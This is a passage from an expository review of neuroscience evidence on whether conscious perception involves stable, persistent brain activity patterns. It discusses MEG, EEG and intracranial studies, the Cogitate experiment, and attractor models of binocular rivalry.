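Some people who survive a coma wake up but show no sign of awareness, a condition called the vegetative state. Others are in a minimally conscious state and show definite but inconsistent signs of awareness, such as sometimes following a command. Doctors tell these conditions apart mainly by behaviour, but many patients cannot speak or move reliably, so a measure that doesn't depend on their cooperation would be useful.

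Schurger and colleagues applied directional variance to EEG recordings from patients with disorders of consciousness who were listening to sounds. The values differed by degrees, in line with the patients' clinical diagnoses. This extends the finding from pictures to sounds and from MEG to EEG. It also partly answers the worry that the difference between seen and unseen trials comes from the act of reporting, because the patients were compared without sorting trials by what they said they heard.

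The patient comparison addresses a different question from the visual experiment, in which the same person was awake throughout and saw the stimulus on only some trials. The patients differed in their level of consciousness, or how conscious they were in general. A patient can be fully conscious without noticing a particular sound, so a difference between groups of patients does not show whether the sounds they noticed produced more stable patterns than the ones they missed.

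The patients probably also differed in ways other than awareness. Worse diagnoses tend to go with more extensive brain damage, and damage to the auditory pathway or to long-range connections could make the response to a sound less stable even in a patient who was aware of it. A graded result does not separate these explanations, because damage also varies by degree. It would be better to follow the same patients as they recover, or to compare patients with similar damage but different diagnoses.

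The diagnoses are also somewhat uncertain. Because they rely on behaviour, a patient who is aware but cannot move may be misdiagnosed. If an apparently unconscious patient had unusually stable responses, this could be evidence against the hypothesis or a sign of hidden awareness. Treating it as a sign of awareness would first require independent evidence that the measure is reliable, for example from patients who later recovered and could describe what they had heard.

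### Attention and the act of reporting

Attention can strengthen activity in sensory areas, and Schurger and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that it can do so independently of awareness. In their experiment, people could attend to the face when it was visible, but saw only a flickering square when it was not. The steadier response to the visible face might therefore come from attention to it rather than awareness of it. The equal arrow lengths are evidence against a general boost in activity, but attention might make a pattern more consistent without making it stronger.

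When stimuli are at the threshold, people may already be more alert on the seen trials, and brain activity may be less stable when attention lapses. An experiment could test this by directing attention towards or away from the stimulus and checking whether activity was still more stable on seen trials in both cases. If the difference between seen and unseen trials disappeared once attention was equal, stability would be a correlate of attention.

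Reporting is a harder problem because an experimenter needs some way of knowing what a person saw. Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain that experimenters will overestimate how much brain activity perception involves if they include the decisions and other processes that follow seeing.

In the 2010 experiment, participants pressed keys and placed bets in both conditions, so making a response cannot explain the difference by itself. But when the pictures were visible, participants made an easy decision and expected to win, whereas when the pictures were invisible, they guessed and usually bet low. The blood signal is too slow for the single reading, taken four seconds after the picture appeared, to separate these later events from perception.

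MEG can track the order of events, but the later difference in the 2015 experiment can still be interpreted in more than one way. Schurger and colleagues proposed that conscious perception may involve a temporary stabilisation across the cortex, corresponding to a "global brain-scale decision". They drew on models of decision-making in which a recurrent network chooses between options by settling into one of several attractors. The brain might decide what the stimulus is in this way, and that decision would be part of seeing it. But a person who has to answer "seen" or "unseen" must also decide how to answer, and settling on an answer would also make the network's activity stable.

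Researchers use no-report designs to reduce this confusion. They present a stimulus that people sometimes see and sometimes miss, and infer what people saw without asking them each time. If activity were still steadier on the trials when people saw the stimulus, deciding what to report could not explain the difference. People may still think about what they see without being asked, so these designs reduce the later processes but don't remove them all. The patients' results partly serve the same purpose, but they compare different people.

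### What a steady recording says about attractors

Even if signal strength, rhythms, attention and reporting all failed to explain the result, it would be evidence that the activity persists, but not yet that it is in an attractor. The experiment did not disturb the activity to see whether it would return to the same pattern, and a feedforward network with a steady input would also have a directional variance of 0.

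Lower variability across trials is somewhat better evidence of an attractor. Trials begin with the brain in different states, so if their activity patterns become similar, something has made them converge. An attractor would do this, but so would an input strong enough to override the initial differences. A strong input from the eyes is less likely because the stimulus was barely visible, but a strong input could also come from another part of the brain.

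A direct test would slightly disturb the brain's activity while the person was seeing something, which could be done with a brief magnetic pulse to the cortex or a second faint stimulus. If the pattern were in an attractor, it should move away and then return, and the person should go on seeing the same thing. If the pattern stayed in its new position, the brain would have been holding it without any tendency to restore it. The experimenters would need to make the disturbance too weak to push the activity into another basin, which is difficult to judge in advance for a human brain.

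The recordings also don't show where the stable activity is. In any recording made from outside the skull, a steady signal can hide changing activity underneath. Conversely, a small network might settle completely while everything around it kept changing, and the pattern across the head would then look unstable. A whole-head measure is therefore better suited to testing Maia and Cleeremans's prediction of stability across much of the brain than Mathis and Mozer's prediction of stability in a single module.

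### Independent checks

Another group's results support the finding about reproducibility. Baria and colleagues (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, showed people a faint striped patch for about 50 milliseconds while recording MEG. Activity varied less across trials when people saw the patch. The reduction was widespread and long-lasting, and it came mainly from the direction of the patterns rather than their length, as Schurger and colleagues had found. Schurger adds that in both MEG experiments the difference far outlasted the stimulus. This agreement makes it unlikely that the effect comes from one laboratory's equipment or from dichoptic masking. It does less to rule out later processes such as reporting, because the difference lasts long enough for them to contribute.

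There is also evidence that unseen stimuli can leave lasting activity. In *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information*, King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016) used MEG and machine learning to track what happens to images people fail to see, and concluded that high-level areas of the cortex can partly maintain them. If the activity pattern stays the same during this maintenance, then persistence of a pattern is not sufficient for awareness, unless the pattern is too weak or too brief to meet a theory's threshold. If the pattern changes while the information lasts, the finding is compatible with a stability theory, because such a theory concerns the pattern rather than the information.

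The evidence on whether activity patterns persist within a trial is less consistent. Baria and colleagues found that when participants saw the stimulus, activity was steadier only at higher frequencies and changed faster at the lowest ones.

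## Evidence that activity changes quickly during conscious perception

The faster change that Baria and colleagues found at the lowest frequencies is the opposite of what the stability hypothesis predicts.

### How fast a pattern moves

Eleven people watched a grey screen, where a faint patch of tilted stripes appeared for 33 to 67 milliseconds after an unpredictable wait. The experimenters chose a fixed duration for each person so that they would see the patch about half the time. At least three seconds after the patch appeared, participants said which way the stripes tilted, guessing if necessary, and whether they had seen the patch. They got the tilt right 97 per cent of the time when they reported seeing the patch and 62 per cent of the time when they didn't, so unseen stripes still influenced their guesses.

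With 273 working sensors, the state space has 273 axes. The sensors pick up overlapping signals, so Baria and colleagues could replace these axes with five weighted combinations of sensors and keep 72 per cent of the variation. They then calculated the trajectory velocity, which is the distance the pattern travels through state space per unit of time:

v(t) = ‖x(t) − x(t − Δt)‖ / Δt,

where x(t) is the pattern's position at time t and Δt is the 1.67 milliseconds between readings. If a pattern on two axes moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6) in 10 milliseconds, it travels 5 units, and its velocity is 0.5 units per millisecond. A pattern that persists has a velocity near 0.

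Their main result concerns activity below 5 Hz, or fluctuations that take at least 200 milliseconds each. On seen trials, velocity rose steeply after the patch appeared, peaked at about 400 milliseconds and returned to its starting level after about a second. On unseen trials it rose much less. Averaging could have created this difference if the unseen responses varied more from trial to trial, so Baria and colleagues also measured the velocity of each trial separately, and the difference remained. It also remained when they varied the number of axes from three to all 273, and it appeared again in two more people, each tested on three days.

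They argue that the activity that distinguishes seeing from not seeing is itself changing. The average seen and unseen trajectories were furthest apart at about 500 milliseconds, close to the peak in velocity. A classifier that sorted single trials into seen and unseen reached its highest accuracy, 80 per cent, at 700 milliseconds, when the velocity had passed its peak but had not yet returned to its starting level. The difference between seen and unseen trials is therefore greatest while activity is changing rapidly, though not exactly when it is changing fastest.

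### Fast, robust and reproducible at once

In some recurrent networks, small differences grow as the activity speeds up, so runs that start almost alike end far apart. To test whether this happened on seen trials, Baria and colleagues measured how widely the trials were scattered in state space. They took the standard deviation across trials on each of the five axes and multiplied the five results to get a volume. On seen trials, this volume shrank by as much as 47.7 per cent compared with its level before the patch. On unseen trials with a correct answer, it shrank by 18.0 per cent. Multiplying the five results makes the change look larger than it is on any one axis. If the scatter fell equally on every axis, the fall on each would be about 12 per cent for the seen trials and about 4 per cent for the unseen ones.

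Trials can converge while the activity moves quickly. In a simple example system, the activity advances by 1 on the first axis at each step and halves its distance from 0 on the second.

| Step | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Gap between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.4) | 1.2 |
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | (1, −0.2) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (2, 0.2) | (2, −0.1) | 0.3 |

The activity moves at least one unit per step, so it doesn't persist. It is robust because the initial difference on the second axis decays. It is also reproducible, as long as the stimulus starts every trial at the same point on the first axis, because a trial that started a step late would stay a step behind.

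Biyu He, one of the three researchers, calls this kind of activity "robust, transient dynamics". In a 2018 review, she describes the trajectory as a chain of points, each of which attracts activity from most directions but lets it leave in one. The activity therefore moves towards the path from the sides and then along it, without coming to rest.

Baria and colleagues suggest that there are two robust trajectories, each with its own basin. One leads to seeing the patch and the other to missing it. On this account, the brain's state when the patch appears helps determine which trajectory the activity follows, so large initial differences can change the outcome. The proposal keeps the idea of a basin from attractor theories but drops the idea that the activity stops at the bottom.

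Like Schurger and colleagues' experiment, this one did not disturb the activity, so its evidence for robustness is indirect. Some of the similarity between seen trials also preceded the stimulus, since the direction of the pattern already varied less on those trials during the 400 milliseconds before the patch appeared. But the volume shrank further afterwards, which a difference in starting states cannot explain by itself.

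### Testing a classifier at other moments

A high velocity can mean that one pattern is replacing another, or that a single pattern is growing stronger and then fading, which also moves activity through state space but keeps the pattern's direction the same. Temporal generalization can distinguish these cases. Researchers train a classifier on brain activity at one moment and test it at every other moment. The classifier should still work if the same pattern is present, though less reliably if the pattern has faded, and should fail if a different pattern has taken over.

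For example, a stimulus might raise activity at one sensor after 300 milliseconds and at another after 600. A classifier trained on data from 300 milliseconds relies on the first sensor, so it fails at 600. Researchers plot the results for all pairs of training and testing times on a square grid. A lasting pattern fills a block of the grid, whereas a series of brief patterns produces a thin diagonal line, where training and testing times are nearly the same.

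Baria and colleagues trained classifiers to separate seen from unseen trials. For about a second, starting 200 milliseconds after the patch appeared, each classifier worked only near the time it was trained on, so the pattern itself was changing and not only its strength. After that, the classifiers worked over a wide range of times until the recording ended. Baria and colleagues suggest that people were then holding their judgement in memory until the questions came. A defender of the stability hypothesis could instead say that people became conscious of the patch only when the pattern stopped changing, but this would place the experience about a second after a 50-millisecond flash.

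Up to 1.8 seconds before the patch appeared, classifiers could also predict whether a person would see it. This early difference was modest, and it was clear in only five of the eleven people when each was analyzed separately. It may reflect attention or some other form of readiness. Classifiers trained at one moment before the patch appeared also worked at other moments before it, so the underlying pattern was stable. A stable pattern was therefore associated with seeing the patch, but it occurred before the patch was shown.

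### How long a seen location lasts

Classifiers that separate seen from unseen trials may pick up alertness or the decision to answer "seen". Salti and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, trained theirs to identify the stimulus instead. They analysed recordings from twelve people who saw a short line in one of eight positions for 33 milliseconds before a mask appeared. People indicated the position as fast as they could, then said whether they had seen the line or guessed. When they said they had guessed, they were still right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Salti and colleagues could therefore compare seen and unseen trials in which the stimulus was the same and people had given the same correct response.

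For about 270 milliseconds, brain activity carried equally good information about the position on seen and unseen trials. After that, it carried more on seen trials, but the patterns on those trials also changed sooner. A classifier trained on activity from this later period kept at least half of its initial performance for an average of 201 milliseconds on seen trials and 382 milliseconds on unseen ones.

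Salti and colleagues propose that a seen position passes through about four stages, each lasting roughly 160 milliseconds, while an unseen position stays in a single state and slowly decays. They base this on global workspace theory, which predicts that conscious processing is a series of states, each stable for 100 to 300 milliseconds. The proposal therefore still includes stability, and it resembles the way Mathis and Mozer's addition network moved from one settled state to the next. On this account, a seen position differs from an unseen one in that one stage passes it on to the next. Duration cannot be what makes the position conscious, because the unseen pattern lasts longer.

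The half-performance measure may exaggerate the difference. For example, a lingering pattern might raise a classifier's performance 3 points above chance on both seen and unseen trials, while a brief pattern adds another 4 points on seen trials only. Performance on seen trials would then start at 7 points above chance and fall to 3, less than half, as soon as the brief pattern ended. The measure would give a shorter duration for seen trials even if the lingering pattern lasted equally long on both. This is a realistic possibility because Salti and colleagues found that seen trials contained the information present on unseen trials and additional information.

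The signals were also weak. In the later period, the classifier gave the correct position an average probability of 16.2 per cent on seen trials and 15.5 per cent on unseen ones. Salti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that people attended to a single feature and reported it on every trial, unlike in most everyday seeing.

### Unseen patterns that persist

King and colleagues also used temporal generalization in their study of unseen images. Twenty people saw a tilted striped patch for 17 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They had to remember its tilt and compare it with that of a second patch, which appeared 800 milliseconds after the first. They also rated the first patch's visibility from 0 (no experience of it) to 3 (a clear experience). When they rated it 0, they still judged the tilt correctly 58 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance.

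King and colleagues simulated several ways the brain could keep this information and compared the predictions with their recordings. The recordings best fit a series of stages. A classifier trained at one moment did not work at every other moment, as it should have if a single pattern held the information throughout. Classifiers trained early continued to work only weakly, although they should have kept working well if only the earliest visual stages held the information. The early stages were brief, and for detecting the patch they lasted about as long whether or not people saw it. The later stages held their patterns for longer, especially when people reported seeing the patch.

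| What the classifier had to identify | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a line (Salti and colleagues) | 201 ms | 382 ms |
| Presence of a patch (King and colleagues) | 442–477 ms | 288 ms |
| Tilt of a patch (King and colleagues) | 263–363 ms | 94 ms |

The two groups calculated these durations differently, so the seen and unseen figures are best compared within each row. King and colleagues' results favour the stability hypothesis, since the later patterns lasted longer when people saw the patch. But the patterns used to detect the patch's presence lasted nearly the same time at all three higher ratings. If awareness increased smoothly with persistence, their duration should have kept rising as impressions went from weak to clear.

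These results make it hard to treat persistence as sufficient for consciousness. An unseen patch left a pattern that persisted for more than a quarter of a second in the later stages of processing. Requiring a pattern to last 350 milliseconds would exclude it, but the same rule would exclude the seen positions in Salti and colleagues' experiment and include the unseen ones. No minimum duration could include the seen positions in that experiment while excluding the unseen ones, because the unseen patterns lasted longer.

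A defender of the proposal could say that unseen patterns are too weak to be conscious, however long they last. Consciousness would then require strength as well as persistence, which is close to Cleeremans's view.

The classifier results also may not show how long patterns last on individual trials. If the brain's response starts at different times on different trials, a classifier trained at one moment can work at many others even when each response is brief. King and colleagues tested for this by removing activity slower than 2 Hz. Their classifiers still worked at the time points they were trained on, but no longer generalized across late time points. They concluded that the late generalization came from slow, sustained responses on individual trials.

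Another possibility is that some of the patches rated as unseen were faintly visible. King and colleagues point out that people may give a rating of 0 both when they are confident that nothing appeared and when they have a very weak experience. If people had a weak experience on many of the trials they rated 0, the persistent patterns on those trials would not be evidence against the claim that stability is sufficient for consciousness.

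### Slow and fast activity

Schurger and colleagues found steadier activity on seen trials, while Salti and colleagues found patterns that changed sooner. Baria and colleagues propose that both results are correct and that the two groups' methods were sensitive to different frequencies. In their own recordings, activity from 5 to 30 Hz changed more slowly on seen trials, and activity below 5 Hz changed faster. They found no difference in velocity above 30 Hz.

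They then analysed all activity up to 30 Hz together. The velocity fell on seen trials, in line with Schurger and colleagues' result. But classifiers trained on the same combined signal still detected the rapidly changing slow activity, as Salti and colleagues' result would suggest. Both findings thus appeared in one set of recordings, which is good evidence that the choice of measure matters.

Fast activity dominates the combined velocity because it covers more distance in the same time. If a fast component moves at 40 units a second along one axis and a slow component at 8 units a second along another, their combined velocity is √(40² + 8²) = 40.8. If the fast component drops to 32 and the slow one doubles to 16, the combined velocity falls to 35.8. Classifiers, by contrast, rely on patterns that recur from trial to trial, so a fast rhythm that is at a different point in its cycle on each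 trial is of little use to them.

This reconciliation is incomplete. Baria and colleagues did not reanalyse the earlier recordings, and their velocity measure depends on the strength of activity, whereas directional variance does not. The review by He attributes the steadiness that Schurger and colleagues found mainly to beta and gamma rhythms, but gamma rhythms lie above 30 Hz, where the velocity did not differ. The reconciliation also does not easily explain the results of King and colleagues, who used classifiers, as Salti and colleagues did, but found longer-lasting patterns on seen trials. Those patterns depended on slow activity, so something besides frequency must explain the disagreement between the two studies, perhaps the task or the feature that the classifiers had to identify.

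Even if the reconciliation is right, it gives little support to the hypothesis that conscious contents have persistent patterns. A classifier could not distinguish seen from unseen trials using the pattern of 5 to 15 Hz activity at each moment, and it did only marginally better than chance using the strength of this activity. A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that it concerns how long a pattern lasts, not which pattern it is, and that the steadiness of this activity differed between seen and unseen trials.

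But a filter that keeps only activity from 5 to 15 Hz removes almost everything that stays constant. A pattern that lasted half a second would appear in the filtered signal mainly when it began and ended. The lower velocity in this band probably reflects a weaker rhythm. If the amplitude of a 10 Hz rhythm halves, its velocity also halves, even though its frequency is unchanged. A lasting pattern would have to appear in the slow activity, where the pattern changed faster on seen trials.

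This result is compatible with some versions of the hypothesis. If the brain goes through a series of patterns that each last 160 milliseconds, a filter that keeps only activity below 5 Hz will blur them into continuous change. Baria and colleagues' slow signal therefore cannot rule out the brief stable states that Salti and colleagues propose. Because the recordings cover the whole head, they count more against Maia and Cleeremans's theory than against Mathis and Mozer's.

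He draws the stronger conclusion that in the frequency range most relevant to conscious perception, large-scale activity is less stable when people see a stimulus. The review responds to a 2017 article by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, which described conscious representations as both stable and reproducible. He accepts that they are reproducible, but distinguishes how long a response lasts from how stable it is. Activity can stay above its normal level for a second while the pattern keeps changing, so long-lasting activity is not enough to show that a network has settled. The review relies heavily on the experiment He conducted with Baria and Maniscalco, so it is not independent support for their result.

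### Later tests

*Exploring the role of expectations and stimulus relevance on stimulus-specific neural representations* (Meijs, Mostert and colleagues, 2019) studied the attentional blink with MEG recordings from nineteen people. Letters appeared one after another, each for 92 milliseconds, and people looked for two targets. They often missed the second, a D or a K, when it came 275 milliseconds after the first. A classifier could identify this letter from about 100 to 1,200 milliseconds after it appeared if people reported it, but only until about 410 milliseconds if they missed it. Classifiers also generalized more widely across time for reported letters, which agrees with King and colleagues' results but not with Salti and colleagues'.

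Part of this difference could come from the first target letter, which often predicted the second. The classifier seemed to identify the second letter before it appeared, probably from traces of the first. People also reported the second letter more often when it was the one they expected, so the first letter predicted it better on reported trials. This may have made the second letter's pattern seem to last longer than it did.

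The same people also did a task in which they watched for an occasional change in a letter's brightness and did not need to know which letter it was. The classifier could still identify the letters, but only from a series of brief patterns, and no lasting pattern followed. Meijs and colleagues link the lasting pattern to deciding which letter had appeared. If people clearly saw the letters in the brightness task, they did so without a lasting pattern that MEG could detect. But nobody asked them which letters they had seen, so they may have noticed the brightness and overlooked the shapes.

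Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, looked for activity that reflects how vivid an experience is, regardless of what the person sees. They reanalysed recordings from seventeen people who had rated how clearly they saw a masked square or diamond. Activity that tracked the ratings was similar for the two shapes, and it changed rapidly, so classifiers trained at one moment did not work at distant ones. This agrees with what Baria and colleagues found in the first second after the patch. But Meijs and colleagues trained a classifier to separate reported from missed letters, regardless of the letter, and it worked over a wide range of times. They attribute this to a large, late brain response that resembles the P3, which some researchers associate with reporting a stimulus rather than seeing it.

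In all of these experiments, the stimulus disappeared within a tenth of a second. The activity may have kept changing partly because no input remained to keep it stable. Baria and colleagues suggest testing whether slow activity stabilises when a stimulus stays visible for longer.

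## Neural patterns while a stimulus stays in view

If a stable pattern of activity makes a content conscious, the pattern should last as long as the experience does. Brief flashes cannot test this because the stimulus disappears before the brain has finished responding to it. Two research groups have therefore recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures for up to a second and a half. Research on binocular rivalry instead examines cases in which the pictures stay the same but the experience changes.

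### Recordings from inside the skull

*Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (Vishne, Gerber and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from ten people who had electrodes on the surface of the brain in preparation for epilepsy surgery. Each electrode picks up activity from the tissue close to it, so the signals are much less mixed than in recordings from outside the head. The patients looked at grey pictures of faces, watches, other objects and animals, each shown for 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. They pressed a button only for occasional targets, such as a picture of clothing, and the researchers left those trials out, so the results don't include activity from making a report.

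The analysis used activity between 70 and 150 Hz, which follows the firing of nearby neurons, at the 430 electrodes that responded to the pictures. The response peaked soon after a picture appeared, and by 800 to 900 milliseconds it had fallen by about 82 per cent in the main regions, although the picture was still in view. Activity at single electrodes also became much less useful for distinguishing one category from another.

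Classifiers that combined all the electrodes in a region did far better. Given one face and one watch, a classifier using the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, would pick out the face 99.8 per cent of the time on average between 100 and 900 milliseconds. For the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, the figure was 92.4 per cent. Many weak signals can add up to a reliable one. For example, if each of 100 electrodes responded more strongly to faces than to watches by 0.4 standard deviations, with independent random variations, a single electrode would pick out the face 61 per cent of the time, but all 100 together would do so 99.8 per cent.

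Classifiers trained on activity from soon after a picture appeared could still tell faces from watches near the end of its presentation, and those trained on late activity also worked on early activity. The difference between the two categories therefore persisted, most clearly in the ventral temporal cortex. There it lasted for about 450 milliseconds after a 300-millisecond picture disappeared, and about 230 milliseconds after a picture shown for 900 or 1,500 milliseconds. The patients did not report how long each picture seemed to last, so it is unclear whether they continued to experience it during this extra time.

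In the prefrontal and parietal cortex, information about the picture's category was mostly limited to 150 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, however long it stayed in view. These regions had fewer responsive electrodes, which could have hidden a weaker lasting signal. But when Vishne and colleagues reduced the number of electrodes in the visual regions to match the prefrontal cortex, they still found lasting category information there.

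People see a particular face rather than a generic one, so the researchers also looked for information about individual pictures. Five patients had seen the same 60 pictures at least twice. For each viewing, the researchers measured how much the response to each picture differed from the response to every other, and checked whether the same set of differences appeared on the next viewing. The differences reappeared in the ventral temporal cortex for as long as the picture was in view, even after the researchers statistically removed the differences between categories. The result for the occipital cortex was less robust, and the information in the prefrontal and parietal cortex was weak and brief.

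### A lasting category in a changing pattern

These results show that information about a picture persists, which is not the same as the activation pattern persisting. Three invented electrodes illustrate the difference:

| | Response to a face | Response to a watch |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the picture appears | (5, 3, 8) | (3, 5, 8) |
| Later, with the picture still in view | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |

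Only the difference between the first two electrodes is the same at both times. A classifier that labels a pattern "face" whenever the first electrode is more active than the second is therefore right both times. But the response to the face has lost about two thirds of its length and its direction has turned by 55 degrees, so the whole pattern has changed considerably by either Mathis and Mozer's measure or Schurger's.

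Vishne and colleagues propose that experience depends on an "experience subspace", meaning the dimensions of state space in which the distinctions between pictures stay stable. Activity in the other dimensions may be noise or serve other functions. The proposal would explain why a picture doesn't seem to fade as the response to it weakens, and why a repeated picture looks the same although neurons respond less to it.

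The proposal keeps the idea of stability but applies it to one subspace of the activity, which requires a way to choose that subspace. Vishne and colleagues found theirs by looking for lasting differences between the responses to different pictures, so they defined it by the stimulus and not by what people experienced. Retinal signals presumably also differ in a lasting way between a face and a watch, but few theorists would say that this makes retinal activity conscious. To show that the subspace matters for experience, one would need pictures that people sometimes fail to see. The researchers used only clearly visible ones, and they acknowledge that the brain might encode unseen pictures in the same way.

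A feedforward network's output also stays steady while its input is steady, so a steady pattern isn't evidence of settling either. The information that remained after the picture disappeared is better evidence of self-sustaining activity, but a slowly decaying response would look similar.

### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium used a similar design to test two theories of consciousness against each other (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers who favoured neither collected and analysed the data.

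According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of the theory predicted that activity there would represent what a person sees for as long as they see it. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears, and another after it disappears. Between these bursts, the experience would continue, but the brain would store its content without matching activity. If that is right, an experience can last without a stable activation pattern, which contradicts the stability hypothesis.

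The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object. The main analyses of duration used pictures from the categories that did not matter in that block, which required no response or decision. A separate experiment, with a surprise memory test, confirmed that people were conscious of such pictures. The clearest evidence about timing came from 34 patients with electrodes inside the skull, of whom the analyses of lasting information included 28:

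| Information | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Lasting | Brief, after the picture appears |
| Which object | Lasting | Not found |
| Which way a face is turned | Weak, gone after 0.5 seconds | Not found |

As in the earlier experiment, information about the picture's category persisted even though much of the neural activity did not. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was in view. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, 8 recorded such lasting activity, and most of the others responded only when the face first appeared.

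The result for face direction is the hardest for a stability theory to explain. People looking at a face for 1.5 seconds presumably go on seeing which way it is turned. If so, this part of their experience lasted a second longer than any pattern the researchers could find for it. It is hard to attribute this to poor sensitivity, because classifiers could identify the direction from the same region with about 95 per cent accuracy when the researchers averaged small groups of trials. A defender of the theory could say that people may have stopped noticing the direction because it never mattered for the task, but nobody asked the participants whether they had. Ferrante and colleagues leave open how the brain maintains this information.

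In the MEG data, classifiers for the stimulus category worked over long periods at the back of the cortex and over short ones in the prefrontal cortex, consistent with the recordings from electrodes inside the skull. But when the researchers measured the similarity of the patterns over time, the MEG data supported neither theory. MEG can miss a lasting pattern that those electrodes detect, which is a reason for caution about earlier MEG studies that found none.

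None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts of activity both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, though many responded when it appeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 commentary, agrees with the consortium that insensitive recordings cannot explain this, and adds that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. The missing second burst is a problem for workspace theory's account of how an experience ends, but it does not by itself show that lasting activity sustains the experience until then.

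Both experiments count against the idea, suggested by Maia and Cleeremans's account, that the whole brain holds a conscious content in a stable pattern. They fit better with Mathis and Mozer's view that a single module can do so. Maia and Cleeremans could reply that the prefrontal cortex helps sustain the winning coalition without representing the picture. Vishne and colleagues allow for such a role, and for lasting information in slower rhythms or in places without electrodes.

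Alternatively, experience may be less continuous than it seems. If two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places, people see a single disc that moves and changes colour on the way. The brain has no information about the second colour until the second flash, so the experience of the change must form afterwards. Some theorists infer that people are conscious only at separate moments, when the brain updates its interpretation. Brief prefrontal activity would then match experience better than lasting visual activity. But other theorists have explained the same illusion without denying that experience is continuous.

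The consortium also tested whether early visual areas and the areas that distinguish faces from objects stay synchronised while a picture is in view, as integrated information theory predicts, but found only brief synchronisation. If feedback between these areas kept the pattern stable, one might expect the synchronisation to last longer. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, and loops within a single area could also sustain a pattern. Recordings from individual neurons would help locate such loops, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* sets out plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

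In both experiments, the picture and the experience of it began and ended at nearly the same times. A lasting pattern might therefore reflect the input rather than awareness.

### When the picture stays and the experience changes

Binocular rivalry separates the stimulus from what the person perceives, because the images stay constant while the person sees first one and then the other. Huguet and Rinzel (2015), in *Multistability in Perception Dynamics*, describe this as one of many cases in which perception switches while the stimulus stays the same. In hearing, for example, people sometimes hear a repeating pattern of high and low tones as one galloping melody and sometimes as two separate streams.

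In these cases, people rarely experience both interpretations at once. Attention can delay the switches but not prevent them. Their timing is irregular, and how long one interpretation lasts is of little or no use in predicting how long the next will last. In binocular rivalry, Levelt (1967) measured an average period of about 2.6 seconds, with large differences between people. That is several times longer than any of the patterns lasted in the experiments with brief flashes.

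In monkeys, the proportion of neurons that fire in step with what the animal sees increases along the visual pathway. Vishne and colleagues cite a more recent monkey experiment in which neurons in high-level visual areas simultaneously carried information about both the perceived image and the suppressed one. A classifier using the whole population could still track what the animal was seeing. If the information about the suppressed image also lasts for seconds, it is a problem for the claim that a persistent representation is sufficient for consciousness. A defender of that claim would have to say that the suppressed image's pattern is too weak, or that the conscious pattern is the one across the whole population.

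### Two populations that inhibit each other

Rumelhart and colleagues' network settled on one view of the Necker cube and stayed there. Models of rivalry add the missing process that makes the network leave its stable state. They usually have two populations of neurons, A and B, one for each interpretation, and each inhibits the other. A simplified version of the equations that Huguet and Rinzel give is

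τ dr_A/dt = −r_A + f(I_A − w r_B − g a_A + n_A),

τ_a da_A/dt = −a_A + r_A.

Here r_A is the firing rate of population A, I_A is its input from the image, w r_B is the inhibition from population B, and n_A is random noise. Adaptation, a_A, is a kind of fatigue that builds up while the population is active and fades when it is quiet. It changes slowly because τ_a is much larger than τ, and g sets the strength of its effect. Population B follows the same equations with A and B swapped.

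Suppose f gives 1 when the total input is positive and 0 otherwise, each image provides an input of 1, and w = 2. Without fatigue or noise, if A is on and B is off, A receives 1 and B receives 1 − 2 = −1, so A stays on and B stays off. The opposite state is just as stable, so the network has two point attractors.

In some of the models that Huguet and Rinzel describe, adaptation is strong enough to remove both stable states. The active population's activity weakens until the other population takes over, and then the roles reverse. Such a network alternates regularly without any noise, and its attractor is the whole cycle. With weak adaptation, such as g = 0.5 in the example above, the input to A never falls below 0.5. Both states remain attractors, and only noise can make the network switch.

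If fatigue drives the switches, each interpretation persists for a couple of seconds without being a point attractor. That would satisfy a theory of consciousness that requires only persistence, but not Mathis and Mozer's, which requires an attractor. If noise drives the switches, each interpretation could meet both requirements.

### Noise and the length of percepts

Most early models of perceptual bistability used neural fatigue to explain switches between percepts. In *Noise-Induced Alternations in an Attractor Network Model of Perceptual Bistability*, Moreno-Bote, Rinzel and Rubin (2007) argued that noise causes the switches and that they would stop without it. They built two versions of their network model, one using average firing rates and the other using spiking neurons.

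One finding they wanted to explain is that people switch more often when both images are stronger, for example when they have more contrast. Their explanation starts from an energy function, which Kim and Taillefumier, in *Modeling Perceptual Bistability*, give as

E(x) = x²(x² − 2) + I_A(x − 1)² + I_B(x + 1)²,

where x is the firing rate of A minus that of B. The function has two valleys, one for each percept, and a hill between them. When both inputs equal I, with I below 1, the valleys lie at x² = 1 − I and the hill rises (1 − I)² above them. Increasing I from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the hill from 0.81 to 0.49, so noise can push the network across it more often.

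The same function explains what happens when one image becomes weaker. If both inputs are 0.2, each valley is 0.64 deep. Reducing I_B to 0.1 makes A's valley 0.92 deep but leaves B's at 0.55. As a result, the person sees A for longer each time, while B's periods shorten only a little. Levelt had observed this pattern in people. Brascamp (2006) found that it holds only within a limited range of contrasts and reverses outside that range. This simple function does not reproduce the reversal.

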